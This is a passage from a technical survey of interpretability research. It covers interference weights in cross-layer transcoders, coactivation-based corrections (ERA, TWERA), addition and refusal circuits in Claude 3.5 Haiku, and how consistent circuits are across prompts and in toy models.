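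The vectors of a trained transcoder are not random, because related features often have similar directions and training tends to reduce any interference that worsens the model's predictions. But training does little to remove a weight that never affects the output. In these transcoders, a feature stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold. If a source is active while the target is far below its threshold, even a large positive weight adds to the target's input without switching it on, so the weight has no effect on the output and can remain after training.

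### Which features are ever active together

To find out whether the game feature was typical, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from their pruned graphs for addition prompts, spread evenly across the layers. They calculated every virtual weight into and out of these features. Then they recorded which pairs ever coactivated, meaning both features were active on the same token, in about 150 million tokens of the transcoder's training data. If a pair never coactivated, they counted the weight between the two features as unused.

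Most of the weights were small, and most of the small ones were unused. The researchers divided the weights into ranges, and in many of these ranges, fewer than 10% of the weights connected features that were ever active together.

This part of the result is expected by chance. About 88 of the 10 million features are active on an average token, so an average feature is active roughly 1,300 times in 150 million tokens. Two such features, if unrelated, would both be active on about one token in 13 billion, so the chance of seeing them together even once in this sample is about 1%.

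The large positive weights are more informative, because a large positive weight that the model uses should join features that are active together. Yet a significant share of the positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, the largest one in a million, were unused as well. If the researchers used their largest transcoder, the 1,000 features have more than nine billion connections, and the top millionth contains over 9,000 weights, too many for the pattern to depend on a few odd cases.

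Ameisen and colleagues call this suggestive of interference rather than conclusive, mainly because their sample may have missed the tokens on which a connection matters. That could easily happen with features this rare. If a source contributes to a target on one in a thousand of the tokens where the target is active, we would expect only about 1.3 coactivations in the whole sample for an average target, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in four. They also chose all 1,000 features from addition graphs, so the share of unused weights could be different for features in general.

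*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which shares two authors with the earlier study, says more bluntly that the earlier researchers suggested the unused weights were interference "without further evidence". It also says the check was done on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the original appendix describes the 18-layer model.

### Averaging edges over many tokens

Researchers can avoid some of the interference by studying only the features active in one narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition. To correct the weights across all domains, they used two formulas based on coactivation statistics.

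Their starting point is the edge on a single token. If source $s$ and target $t$ are both active, the residual-direct part of the edge is $a_s V_{st}$, leaving normalization aside. If the target is inactive, the graph contains no edge, which amounts to an edge of zero. The average over all the tokens in a dataset is the expected residual attribution, or ERA:

$$\mathrm{ERA}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s V_{st}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}$$

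Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average, and $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 on tokens where the target is active and 0 elsewhere. The virtual weight is the same on every token, so we can take it outside the average. The remaining average depends on the two features' activations. It grows when the source is more strongly active on tokens where the target is active, and when the target is active more often.

ERA is therefore close to the result of drawing a graph for every text in the dataset, keeping only the edges within one position, and averaging them. The match isn't exact for the 18-layer model, which has normalization, because the formula contains no denominator. But ERA takes far less computation than drawing the graphs. With 88 active features, fewer than 4,000 pairs coactivate on a typical token. A program can run through the text once, add up the activations for those pairs, and multiply by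 the virtual weights at the end.

Ameisen and colleagues note that Dunefsky and colleagues had already computed this quantity. Unlike an average of attributions between sparse autoencoder features, it can't cancel out, because transcoder activations are never negative and so all the terms have the same sign. The average still doesn't show how the influence is distributed across tokens. An ERA of 0.1 could mean an edge of 0.1 on every token, or an edge of 100 on one token in a thousand.

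ERA also counts a token on which the target is barely active as much as one on which it is strongly active. Weak activations are often polysemantic, so a feature that responds strongly only to games may respond weakly to all sorts of other things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore introduced a second formula, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which uses the target's activation in place of the 0 or 1:

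$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

The fraction is a weighted average of the source's activation, in which each token counts in proportion to how active the target is.

Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[a_t]$ also stops rare targets from getting low scores merely for being rare. Suppose a source has a weight of 1 to some target and an activation of 2 whenever that target is active. If the target is active on one token in 100, the ERA is 0.02, and if it is active on one in 10,000, the ERA is 0.0002. The TWERA is 2 in both cases. The division doesn't change the order of one target's sources, but it can change which targets a source appears to affect most.

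### An example with ten tokens

In a hypothetical dataset of ten tokens, a target is active on two, with activations of 4 and 1. The target has four possible sources.

| Source | When it is active | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On the target's two tokens only, at 3 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| B | Only when the target is inactive | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | On all ten tokens, at 2 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
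| D | Only when the target is inactive | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Source A's activations on the tokens where the target is active add up to 4. Dividing by all ten tokens gives 0.4, and multiplying by the weight of 0.2 gives an ERA of 0.08. For the TWERA, we multiply the two features' activations on each token and add the results, which gives $4 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 13$. Dividing by the sum of the target's activations gives a weighted average of $13/5 = 2.6$. This average is much closer to A's activation of 3 on the first token than to its activation of 1 on the second, because the target is four times as active on the first. Multiplying the average by the weight of 0.2 gives a TWERA of 0.52.

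The correction is meant for cases like Source B, which has the largest positive weight but is active only when the target is off. Removing the weight would lower the input of a feature that is already at zero, so it would not change what the model does on these ten tokens. Both formulas give Source B a score of zero.

### The game feature's connections after the correction

When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them were interpretable. The other "Say a game name" feature and the Ultimate frisbee feature stayed on the list, while many unrelated concepts disappeared. The researchers concluded that the virtual weights contained useful information that interference had obscured.

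The improvement is encouraging, but some of it would probably have come from any ranking that uses coactivation. Features that are active on the same tokens as "Say a game name" are likely to have something to do with games, whatever the weights between them. One could test this by ranking the connections on coactivation alone, or by shuffling the virtual weights before multiplying, and checking whether the list is just as readable. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) makes the first comparison, scoring connections by how often their features coactivate, but only in a toy model, because it was concerned with weights whose role is easier to establish. The two features that appear on both lists are better evidence for the virtual weights, since they ranked highly without any activation data.

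### Small weights with high scores

Ameisen and colleagues also compared TWERA with the raw weights and found that many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values. A weight of exactly zero always has a TWERA of zero, but any other weight can rise in the ranking if the source feature is active enough on the tokens where the target is active. Besides removing large interference weights, the correction therefore changes which connections look important, in a way that depends heavily on the coactivation statistics.

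Some of this reordering is legitimate. If we doubled a feature's activation and halved its decoder vectors, it would write the same thing to the residual stream, but all its outgoing virtual weights would be half as large. The training objective doesn't rule this out, because its sparsity penalty depends on the activation multiplied by the length of the decoder vectors, which stays the same. A source can therefore have small virtual weights just because its activations are large. ERA and TWERA multiply the virtual weights by the source's activations, so they don't depend on the source's arbitrary scale.

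Other changes are harder to defend, because both scores are averages and so favour small, steady contributions over large, occasional ones. Suppose one source has a weight of 0.01 and an activation of 1 whenever the target is active. A second source has a weight of 1 and also an activation of 1, but is active on only one in 200 of the target's tokens. If the target is equally active on all its tokens, the first source has a TWERA of 0.01 and the second has one of 0.005. The first source ranks higher even though it may never affect whether the target is active, and the second may be the only reason the target is active on those tokens.

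Features that are active almost everywhere benefit most. In the ten-token example, source C has the highest scores, though it supplies 0.6 to the target's input on every token, including the eight on which the target is inactive. It can't explain why the target is active on the other two. In effect it adds a constant, like a bias. We can see the problem by writing TWERA in another way:

$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{st} = V_{st}\;\mathbb{E}[a_s]\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s\,a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_s]\,\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

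The last fraction measures how active the two features are together, relative to what we would expect if their activations were unrelated. It is 6.5 for source A and exactly 1 for source C. But C's average activation is five times A's and its weight is larger, so C still ranks first. More generally, a source that is active on most tokens can get a substantial score for any target to which it has an accidental weight.

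The scores also depend on the dataset. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that this limits TWERA as a purely weight-based method, since other text would give other coactivation statistics. Suppose we add an eleventh token to the example without changing the model or the transcoder. On this token, the target is active at 4, source B is active at 2, and source A is inactive. B's TWERA rises from 0 to 1.33, which moves B from the bottom of the ranking to the top, while A's falls to 0.29 and C's stays at 0.60.

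This matters most for unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues point out that interference weights are real connections in the model, even if they serve no purpose, and mention a hypothesis that they are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model go wrong. A score based on ordinary text would discard such weights because ordinary text never uses them. Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that researchers can ignore interference weights when studying whether a model's goals are safe, but they aren't fully convinced.

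### Connections that keep a feature off

Sources B and D have the same scores because neither ever coactivates with the target. But D has a negative weight, and a source with a negative weight can have a large effect on the target without coactivating with it. If the target is off because D is suppressing it, then D completely determines whether the target is active on those tokens. Removing D's weight can therefore switch the target on, which removing a positive weight can't do.

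In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people suppress the features for declining to answer. The more reliably they do this, the less often the two kinds of feature are active together, and the lower the scores for the connections between them. Prompt graphs also miss this kind of suppression. Ameisen and colleagues warn that switching to global weights does not solve the problem if researchers then filter those weights by coactivation.

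ERA also scores partial suppression too low. If a source switches the target off on 99 of 100 tokens but fails on the last because the target's other inputs are too strong, ERA counts only that last token.

The same difficulty affects the check on 1,000 features. Large negative weights were much less common among the pairs that coactivated than among all pairs, but this doesn't show that the weights are interference, because successful suppression would produce the same pattern. It is also unclear whether a negative weight must be either interference or suppression. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model with two groups of features that never occurred together, and found some very large negative weights between the groups. Such a weight does no harm, because the target should be off whenever the source is on, and it may help cancel other interference that would switch the target on.

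*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses a different calculation for this reason. For each token, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* compares the target's actual activation with the activation it would have without the weight. If $f$ is the activation function and $h_t$ is the target's input, the weight's effect on that token is

$$\Delta f = f(h_t) - f(h_t - a_s V_{st})$$

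Suppose source D is active at 1 and contributes −3, and the target's other inputs add up to 2. The total is −1, so the target is off. Without D the total would be 2, and if that is above the threshold, the target would be active at 2. D's effect is therefore −2, whereas this token would add zero to ERA. If the other inputs added up to −4 on another token, the target would be off with or without D, and D's effect would be zero. The calculation therefore shows whether a negative weight actually suppresses the target.

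It also corrects some positive contributions. If a source adds 3 to the target's input and everything else subtracts 2, the edge is 3, but the target's activation is 1, so removing the source can reduce it by at most 1.

Removing one weight at a time still misses suppression by several sources at once. If two sources each contribute −3 and the remaining inputs add up to 2, the target turns on only when we remove both, so each source gets an effect of zero when removed alone.

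The calculation also takes much more computation. ERA separates into a fixed weight and a statistic that a program can collect for coactive pairs alone. The new formula doesn't separate this way because the weight is inside the activation function, and the formula also has to include targets that are off. This is manageable for the tiny model, whose transcoder has 4,096 features. With 10 million features and 88 of them active, a program would have to consider hundreds of millions of pairs on every token instead of fewer than 4,000. For prompt graphs, Ameisen and colleagues suggest a related search for inactive features that would become active if an active one were removed.

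### Connections through attention

ERA and TWERA cover only influence within one token position. When the 18-layer model completes the acronym "DAG", the feature for "Digital" is active at that word, and the features that promote an initial "D" are active at the end of the prompt. They are never active on the same token, so the prompt adds nothing to their ERA, even though the connection between them is essential to the answer. A large data sample wouldn't help, because the formula counts only features that are active on the same token.

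One could calculate a separate global weight for each attention head, but these weights would leave out paths through several heads and wouldn't explain where the heads attend. Ameisen and colleagues expect that a solution will require interpretable features for attention layers or replacements for the heads themselves.

They had some success with global weights. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, they saw that a general feature for harmful requests receives input from features for many specific kinds of harm. But they mostly found the global connections between features hard to understand.

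## Whether a circuit found on one prompt holds for others: two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but researchers usually want to know something more general, such as how the model adds. Ameisen and colleagues made their most thorough attempt to generalize from a single prompt with two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew a graph for one sum, then looked for the same kinds of connections in the virtual weights for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. To deal with interference, they left the weights unchanged and looked only at features active on addition problems, rather than multiplying the weights by coactivation statistics as they did elsewhere.

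### The graph for 36 + 59

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't need the prefix "calc:", but the researchers included it because the 18-layer model does much better with it and they wanted to compare the two models. On prompts of this kind, Claude 3.5 Haiku always gives the right answer and the 18-layer model gives it 98.6% of the time.

To find out what a feature responds to, the researchers ran the model on every prompt of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and plotted the feature's activation at the equals sign on a 100-by-100 grid. A feature for one particular sum appears as a diagonal line, because the sum is the same along the diagonal. A feature for particular last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots.

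According to the graph, the model computes the last digit and the approximate size of the answer in parallel. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature labelled "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any digits. That feature leads to one for sums ending in 5. On the other paths, features for numbers of roughly the right size lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to one for sums near 92. The model then combines the results to get 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

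Ameisen and colleagues call "_6 + _9" a lookup-table feature, because it works like one entry in a memorised addition table. They also explain why the model needs this step. Suppose a feature reads one signal for each of the two numbers. If attention patterns and normalization stay the same, its input $h(x, y)$ is a part that depends on $x$, plus a part that depends on $y$, plus a constant. It follows that

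$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

A feature for sums of exactly 5 should be active on 1+4 and 2+3. If each digit adds a fixed amount to the feature's input, the inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4. So if the first two inputs are above the feature's threshold, at least one of the other two must be too, and the feature will also be active on 1+3 or 2+4. A lookup-table feature, which responds to a single pair of digits, avoids this problem. If each of the two digits adds 1 to its input and its threshold is 1.5, it is active only when both are present. A later feature for sums of 5 can then take its input from the lookup-table features for 1+4 and 2+3. The argument applies to any sum, so it gives some reason to expect lookup-table features on other prompts.

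### Suppressing parts of the circuit

To test the graph, the researchers grouped features with similar roles, reversed the sign of one group's activations, and measured the effect on later groups and on the answer.

Suppressing the features for the final 6 weakened the whole last-digit path, including "_6 + _9" and the features for sums ending in 5, but hardly changed the features for sums near 92. The model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 made the model answer 91, although the last digit of 6+6 would have given 92. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the approximate-size features of either number weakened the size path but not the last-digit path.

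Suppressing features closer to the answer spread the model's probability over several answers. These fell within a range of about 5 without the "_6 + _9" feature, and within a wider range without the final feature for sums ending in 95.

These experiments are good evidence that the two kinds of path are separate and that the model uses both, but weaker evidence for any particular edge. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed, as they do when they calculate edges, so suppressing a feature almost has to weaken the features it connects to directly. Effects further along, such as the change in the answer, are more informative. The researchers also typically tried several ranges of layers for each experiment and reported the range with the largest effect.

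### From one sum to 10,000

The experiments show how the model adds 36 and 59. To find out whether it adds other numbers in the same way, the researchers examined the virtual weights between all features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. For the 18-layer model, they published an interactive view of the resulting 2,931 features.

The threshold of 10 prompts is low enough to keep most features that play a general role in addition. If each of the following features responded exactly as its label suggests, the counts would be:

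| Feature | Active on | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sum ends in 5 | 1,000 prompts | Yes |
| _6 + _9, in either order | 200 prompts | Yes |
| Sum is exactly 95 | 96 prompts | Yes |
| Sum is exactly 5 | 6 prompts | No |
| 36 + 59 and nothing else | 1 prompt | No |

So the graph would leave out a feature that had memorised the answer to a single problem, even though the feature would appear in that problem's attribution graph.

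Most of the edges in the restricted graph made sense given the plots of the features they connect. Features for one of the two numbers lead to lookup-table features, which lead to features for properties of the sum. For example, features that promote an answer ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9" features and "7 + 8" features. The graph for 36+59 could not have included the "7 + 8" connection, because the "7 + 8" features are inactive on that prompt. Five pairs of last digits give a sum ending in 5, and each sum uses only one.

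The virtual weights therefore show many routes through the table and where they meet, while the single-prompt graph shows only one route. The weights also show that the intermediate features promote answers directly, without a later feature first combining them. The approximate-size features promote all the answers in their range, and "_6 + _9" promotes answers ending in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers. Ameisen and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had already found a similar "bag of heuristics" by studying neurons. The virtual weights also show how the heuristics connect.

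Unlike the prompt graph, the restricted graph doesn't show how information about the two numbers reaches the equals sign, because virtual weights leave out attention. It shows only how the model processes that information there.

### Why restricting the domain reduces interference

Interference is a problem mainly because there are so many features to compare. If the 2,931 features came from the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, they make up about 0.03% of its 10 million features, and the pairs among them make up less than one ten-millionth of all pairs.

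In the earlier example with random vectors, about 7,000 of the 10 million sources ranked above the real one by chance. Among 2,931 sources, we would expect about two to do so. The real connection would then be near the top of the list, even though its weight is the same as before.

This method also avoids two problems with TWERA, the coactivation-weighted score. Because it doesn't change the weights, a tiny weight can't rise to the top of the ranking. It can also keep connections through which one feature suppresses another, even if the two features are active on different sums, as long as each is active on at least 10.

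But restricting the domain doesn't remove all interference. A feature for sums near 20 and a feature for sums near 180 are each active on some addition problems but should never be active together, so a large positive weight between them would be interference, and it would still appear in the graph. In this domain, a researcher could find such cases by comparing the two features' plots. The restriction also leaves out everything outside the domain, including whatever else the same features do.

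### Why addition is a favourable case

There are only 10,000 possible prompts of this form, so the researchers could record every feature's activation on all of them. Within this domain, a plot of a feature's activations completely describes what it does, so the researchers didn't need to guess its label from examples.

The difference matters because the researchers made many mistakes when they labelled the same features from ordinary text. For instance, they mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for one for all sums ending in 5, because the next number in the examples usually did end in 5. The plot shows which it is, since a feature for all sums ending in 5 would also be active on 7+8. They also had trouble distinguishing features for approximate size that differed only in precision. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that labels are much worse in areas such as refusals, where there may be dozens of similar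 features and no way to list all the inputs.

The plots also allow a stricter test of the weights. For the "Say a game name" feature, a connection looked sensible if the other feature had anything to do with games. Every feature in the restricted graph has something to do with addition, so a connection between related features is weak evidence that the weights are sensible. The "_7 + _8" feature should promote answers ending in 5 and not answers ending in 4, and its weights may not match this. The researchers describe most edges as interpretable but don't give a percentage, so it's hard to tell how many fail the test.

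### The same features outside arithmetic problems

In the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues checked whether the model also uses the circuit for other wordings and kinds of text. When they asked "What is 36+59?" in a normal conversation, the graph contained the same features as the graph for the shorter prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues also read ordinary text on which the "_6 + _9" feature is active, and much of it contains no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature is active where an observation began at minute 6 and the previous ones lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. It is also active in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published volume 36 in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the model predicts "1995" in such a citation, the graph contains five recognisable features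 from the arithmetic graphs, along with features for when the journal began. When they replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with a "_9 + _9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998.

This is better evidence of a general circuit than more arithmetic prompts would be, because the inputs are so different. It also fits with the virtual weight from "_6 + _9" to the features for sums ending in 5, which is fixed, so the connection works the same way whether a plus sign or a journal's volume number activated the source feature.

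But a connection's weight isn't enough to predict the model's answer, even though the weight is the same on every prompt. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4+5 push the model towards saying "9", as they would on a simple sum. The model still correctly answers 27, because other features detect that the expression has another step, and the 4+5 features also feed into the calculation of that step.

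### Harmful requests

Ameisen and colleagues' other example of success with global weights, from the same companion study, involves features for harmful requests. If someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, it refuses, because the mixture produces a toxic gas. An attribution graph for that prompt can show only the kinds of harm that the prompt involves. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know what else leads to a refusal, so they started from a general feature for harmful requests and traced its strongest inputs, as ranked by TWERA.

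Many of the inputs to the general feature were features for specific kinds of harm, such as backdoors in computer systems. These specific features respond mostly to ordinary documents, while the general feature responds mainly to conversations where a person asks the assistant for something harmful. The general feature's outgoing connections led to features for refusing in later layers.

They compared this with attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts, averaging each feature's influence over the graphs. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these features had strong global connections to one another. Some agreement is expected, because features that matter on the same prompts are often active together, which raises their TWERA. Still, the two methods have different starting points, and the graphs include influence through attention, which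 TWERA leaves out.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about separate kinds of harm during its initial training on text, and that later training connects them to a general feature. As evidence, they report that transcoders trained only on data from the initial training had very few refusal features. This evidence is rather weak, because a transcoder trained on few refusals would probably learn few features for them, whatever the model had learned.

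### No single feature for saying "during"

Features can be too specific to appear in more than a few graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature was active on only some, and features seemed to be more specific in larger transcoders.

This is a case of feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns several narrow features where a researcher would expect one broad one. A graph for one of the twelve prompts might correctly show that a certain feature promotes "during", but that feature might be absent from the next prompt's graph. The researchers usually deal with this by grouping similar features by hand, but this takes a lot of work and makes it hard to check whether a mechanism is general, because different members of the group may be active on each prompt.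 Smaller transcoders have broader features but capture less of what the model does.

The experiment doesn't make clear whether the model has several ways of arriving at "during" or whether the transcoder has split a single way into several features. Virtual weights could help to decide. If all the "say during" features had similar weights to and from the rest of the model, the divisions between them would probably not matter much.

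How widely the model shares a feature also depends on the layer. Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. Features in the middle layers were often active in more than one language, while those in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one. A feature that promotes one English word belongs to the last part of the model, where we expect the least sharing.

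### Different circuits for the same task

In other cases, the model itself seems to do the same task in different ways. For example, Ge and colleagues found that GPT-2 small used different features for the two sentences about John giving Mary a bag, depending on which name came first. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) studied the same task with 3,000 prompts in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They used 15 wordings with both orders of the names, and 100 sets of names, places and objects for each combination.

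Their method follows signals between attention heads in the original model, without transcoders. When a head attends from one token to another, the method searches for the smallest set of earlier contributions whose removal would push that attention weight below a threshold. The search is approximate because trying every set would take too long. The method then repeats the process for the attention heads that supplied those contributions. The resulting circuit explains why heads attend where they do on one prompt, which an attribution graph with frozen attention patterns can't do. However, the method doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer's output, which is what transcoders are for.

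Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly and grouped the circuits by how many connections they had in common. The groups differed between models:

| Model | What the groups of circuits had in common |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | The order of the names |
| Pythia-160M | The wording |
| Gemma-2 2B | Neither, clearly |

In GPT-2 small, the circuits separated cleanly into two groups, one for each order of the names, and the 15 wordings made no clear difference within a group. Head 9 in layer 9 helps copy the correct name in both groups but receives very different signals in each. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair, whereas when it comes first, the model relies on less specific signals about sentence structure. Ge and colleagues had found much the same difference using transcoder features, so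 the result is unlikely to be an artifact of either method.

Some of the differences between wordings in Pythia-160M also have a simple explanation. One sentence says that two people "were commuting to the station" before one gives something "to" the other. The circuit for this sentence marks the second "to" as the place where a name should follow, an extra step that is unnecessary when "to" appears only once.

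The researchers repeated the experiment with 800 prompts in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Two models used mostly the same heads and MLP layers in all four languages, but the signals between these components were partly specific to each language. A researcher who listed only the components would therefore conclude that the circuit is general and miss that it has several versions.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar amount of variation between versions of a task that differ in complexity, syntax or subject. For each pair of versions, it takes the top 5% of edges from each and divides the number in both sets by the number in either. The average was between 0.30 and 0.66 for every combination of task and model, so two versions shared about 46% to 80% of these edges on average.

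### How much of a circuit recurs from one prompt to the next

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much circuits overlap across prompts for six tasks, including two-digit addition, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the model's parts by their estimated effect on the answer and called the top 10% that prompt's circuit. They then calculated what share of an average prompt's circuit consisted of parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

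The result depends almost entirely on the size of the parts. The median share was 88.6% for whole attention heads and MLP layers, but 3.9% for single neurons. Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features in one model, Gemma-2-2B, and found them only slightly more consistent than neurons. They didn't test cross-layer transcoders.

The high figure for heads and layers is less impressive because the same ones recur in every task. Removing a different task's circuit of heads and layers hurt performance almost as much as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 29.4 points for neurons. Addition was an exception. Removing the heads and layers that appeared in its circuit but not in another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. This is another reason not to expect other behaviours to be as easy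 to isolate.

The low figure for neurons may also be misleading. A perfect "_6 + _9" feature is active on 200 of the 10,000 sums, or 2%, so it could never appear in half of the circuits. The sums 36+59 and 47+38 both end in 5 and, as far as the virtual weights show, the model computes that 5 in the same way. But they use different entries in the lookup table, so a measure of how often the same units recur would count this as inconsistency. The two sums share a pattern of connections between kinds of features, which a researcher can see only by comparing what the features do.

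Some of the variation may also come from the methods. Li and Subramani estimated each part's effect in two ways, and for the same task the resulting circuits of heads and layers had an overlap of only 0.23, measured on the same scale as the edge comparison. With the first method alone, the circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Someone comparing circuits from two studies could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference in what the model does.

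### Combining many attribution graphs

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, came closer to testing consistency in attribution graphs themselves. They used cross-layer transcoders, but their graphs explain why the model's internal state represents a concept such as toxicity, rather than why it predicts a particular word. A core of features recurred across prompts, appearing in early layers and persisting through later ones, while the less important parts of the graphs varied. This is more encouraging than the result for "during", perhaps because concepts like toxicity are broad, so features for them would be active on many prompts.

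Palit and colleagues also compared the shapes of the graphs, using 35 measurements such as how densely the nodes are connected and how much of the influence passes through a few of them. They averaged each measurement over all the prompts for a concept and layer, then used the averages to predict how accurately a simple classifier would detect the concept at that layer. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.91.

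*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) applies a similar idea to reasoning mistakes. Its method builds a transcoder graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and looks for structural differences between correct and incorrect steps. Comparing graph shapes avoids the problem of feature splitting, because two graphs can have the same shape without sharing any features. For the same reason, a matching shape does not establish that the model performed the same computation on both prompts.

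## Toy models in which the intended weights are known

Ameisen and colleagues could check the connections between addition features against arithmetic. For most features in a language model, though, nobody knows what the connections should be, so it's hard to say which are interference. Olah and colleagues avoided this problem in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a short note from July 2025, by training small networks on tasks where they had chosen the correct connections themselves. They ask readers to have low confidence in all of the note's claims, and compare it to a colleague describing preliminary experiments for a few minutes at a lab meeting.

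### Copying 100 features through 20 dimensions

Their first network comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which used it to study superposition. The input $x$ is a list of 100 numbers, one for each feature. A matrix $W$ compresses the list to 20 numbers, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it to 100 again:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}W x + b)$$

Training adjusts $W$ and the biases $b$ to make the output $x'$ as close as possible to the input. Each feature is active on 2% of inputs, so an input has two active features on average.

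Olah and colleagues treat this network as 100 very simple circuits, each copying one feature from the input to the output. The product $U = W^{\top}W$ contains the virtual weights from every input feature to every output feature. The intended weights form the identity matrix, with 1 from each feature to itself and 0 everywhere else. The task needs none of the 9,900 off-diagonal entries, so any nonzero ones are candidates for interference.

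The off-diagonal entries of $U$ can't all be zero, because the network has only 20 dimensions. If every feature has a weight of exactly 1 to itself, the diagonal adds up to 100, which is also the sum of the eigenvalues of $U$. At most 20 of those eigenvalues can be nonzero, so the squares of all the entries of $U$ must add up to at least $100^2/20 = 500$. The diagonal contributes 100. The other 9,900 entries must contribute at least 400, so their root-mean-square size is at least 0.2.

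The network can still copy features reasonably well, because few of them are active at once and a negative bias can cancel small unwanted inputs. Negative interference usually does less damage than positive interference, since ReLU turns a negative input into zero. In one fully trained version, with features active on 25% of inputs, Olah and colleagues found features arranged in pentagons. If the features have length 1, the interference weights within a pentagon are about 0.31 and −0.81. The negative ones are nearly as large in magnitude as the intended weights, although the task doesn't require them.

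### Distance from an ideal weight, or effect on the loss

Olah and colleagues discuss two main definitions of an interference weight. One compares each virtual weight with an ideal weight, the one the network would have if its features didn't have to share dimensions:

$$U = U_{\text{ideal}} + U_{\text{interference}}$$

The ideal matrix for the copying network is the identity. With a language model, researchers would have to write out the full matrix of weights between features and train it directly.

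The other definition uses the loss. Researchers set one virtual weight to zero, leave the rest alone, and measure how much worse the network does:

$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(\text{without } U_{ij}) - L(\text{with } U_{ij})$$

A weight is real if the loss rises appreciably, and interference if the loss stays the same or falls. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* later adopted this loss definition, which classifies each whole weight as real or interference instead of splitting it into two parts.

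The definitions can give different results. If a feature copies itself with a weight of 0.7 instead of 1, the missing 0.3 is interference under the ideal-weight definition. Under the loss definition, the 0.7 weight is real because the network does worse without it.

They can also disagree about weights off the diagonal. Suppose two features are always active together at the same strength, and the network gives each a weight of 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the other. Both outputs are then exactly right. The 0.4 is interference according to the ideal-weight definition, since copying doesn't require it, but removing it would raise the loss. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which a network can arrange correlated features so that interference strengthens the signal.

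As with suppression by several sources, removing one weight at a time can mislead, and *Matryoshka attribution* criticizes the loss definition for this reason. If two sources are always active together, with weights of 0.3 and −0.3 to the same target, the weights cancel and removing both would change nothing. Removing either one alone can still raise the loss, so the loss definition may count both as real.

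Olah and colleagues expect training the full matrix to remove interference weights, though a few may remain because features are often slightly polysemantic and those weights lower the loss a little. Training might also change what the features mean or add connections that the compressed network never had. Olah and colleagues suggest learning a mask instead, which can only switch off existing weights, with a small penalty for each weight it keeps.

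Applying either definition to every weight in a large model would take too much computation, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. Anthropic trains cross-layer transcoders with tens of millions of features, and Olah and colleagues worry that they will eventually need billions. Researchers could still apply the definitions to a small sample of weights in a real model to check how well measures that need less computation work.

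### The same network trained from two random seeds

The copying network helps to explain a pattern that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) noticed in a real one-layer transformer. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, they used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the transformer's MLP layer, then calculated how much each feature raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. These "logit weights" are virtual weights from features to outputs. For a feature that responds to Arabic script, most of the weights formed a large peak around zero, while the weights to tokens used to write Arabic characters formed a much smaller peak at large positive values.

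Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer on the same dataset, with different random starting weights. It had a very similar Arabic feature, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91. Both features had high logit weights for Arabic tokens, but their weights in the central peak were fairly unrelated. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the central peak was interference, and that the model would ideally have had weights of zero there.

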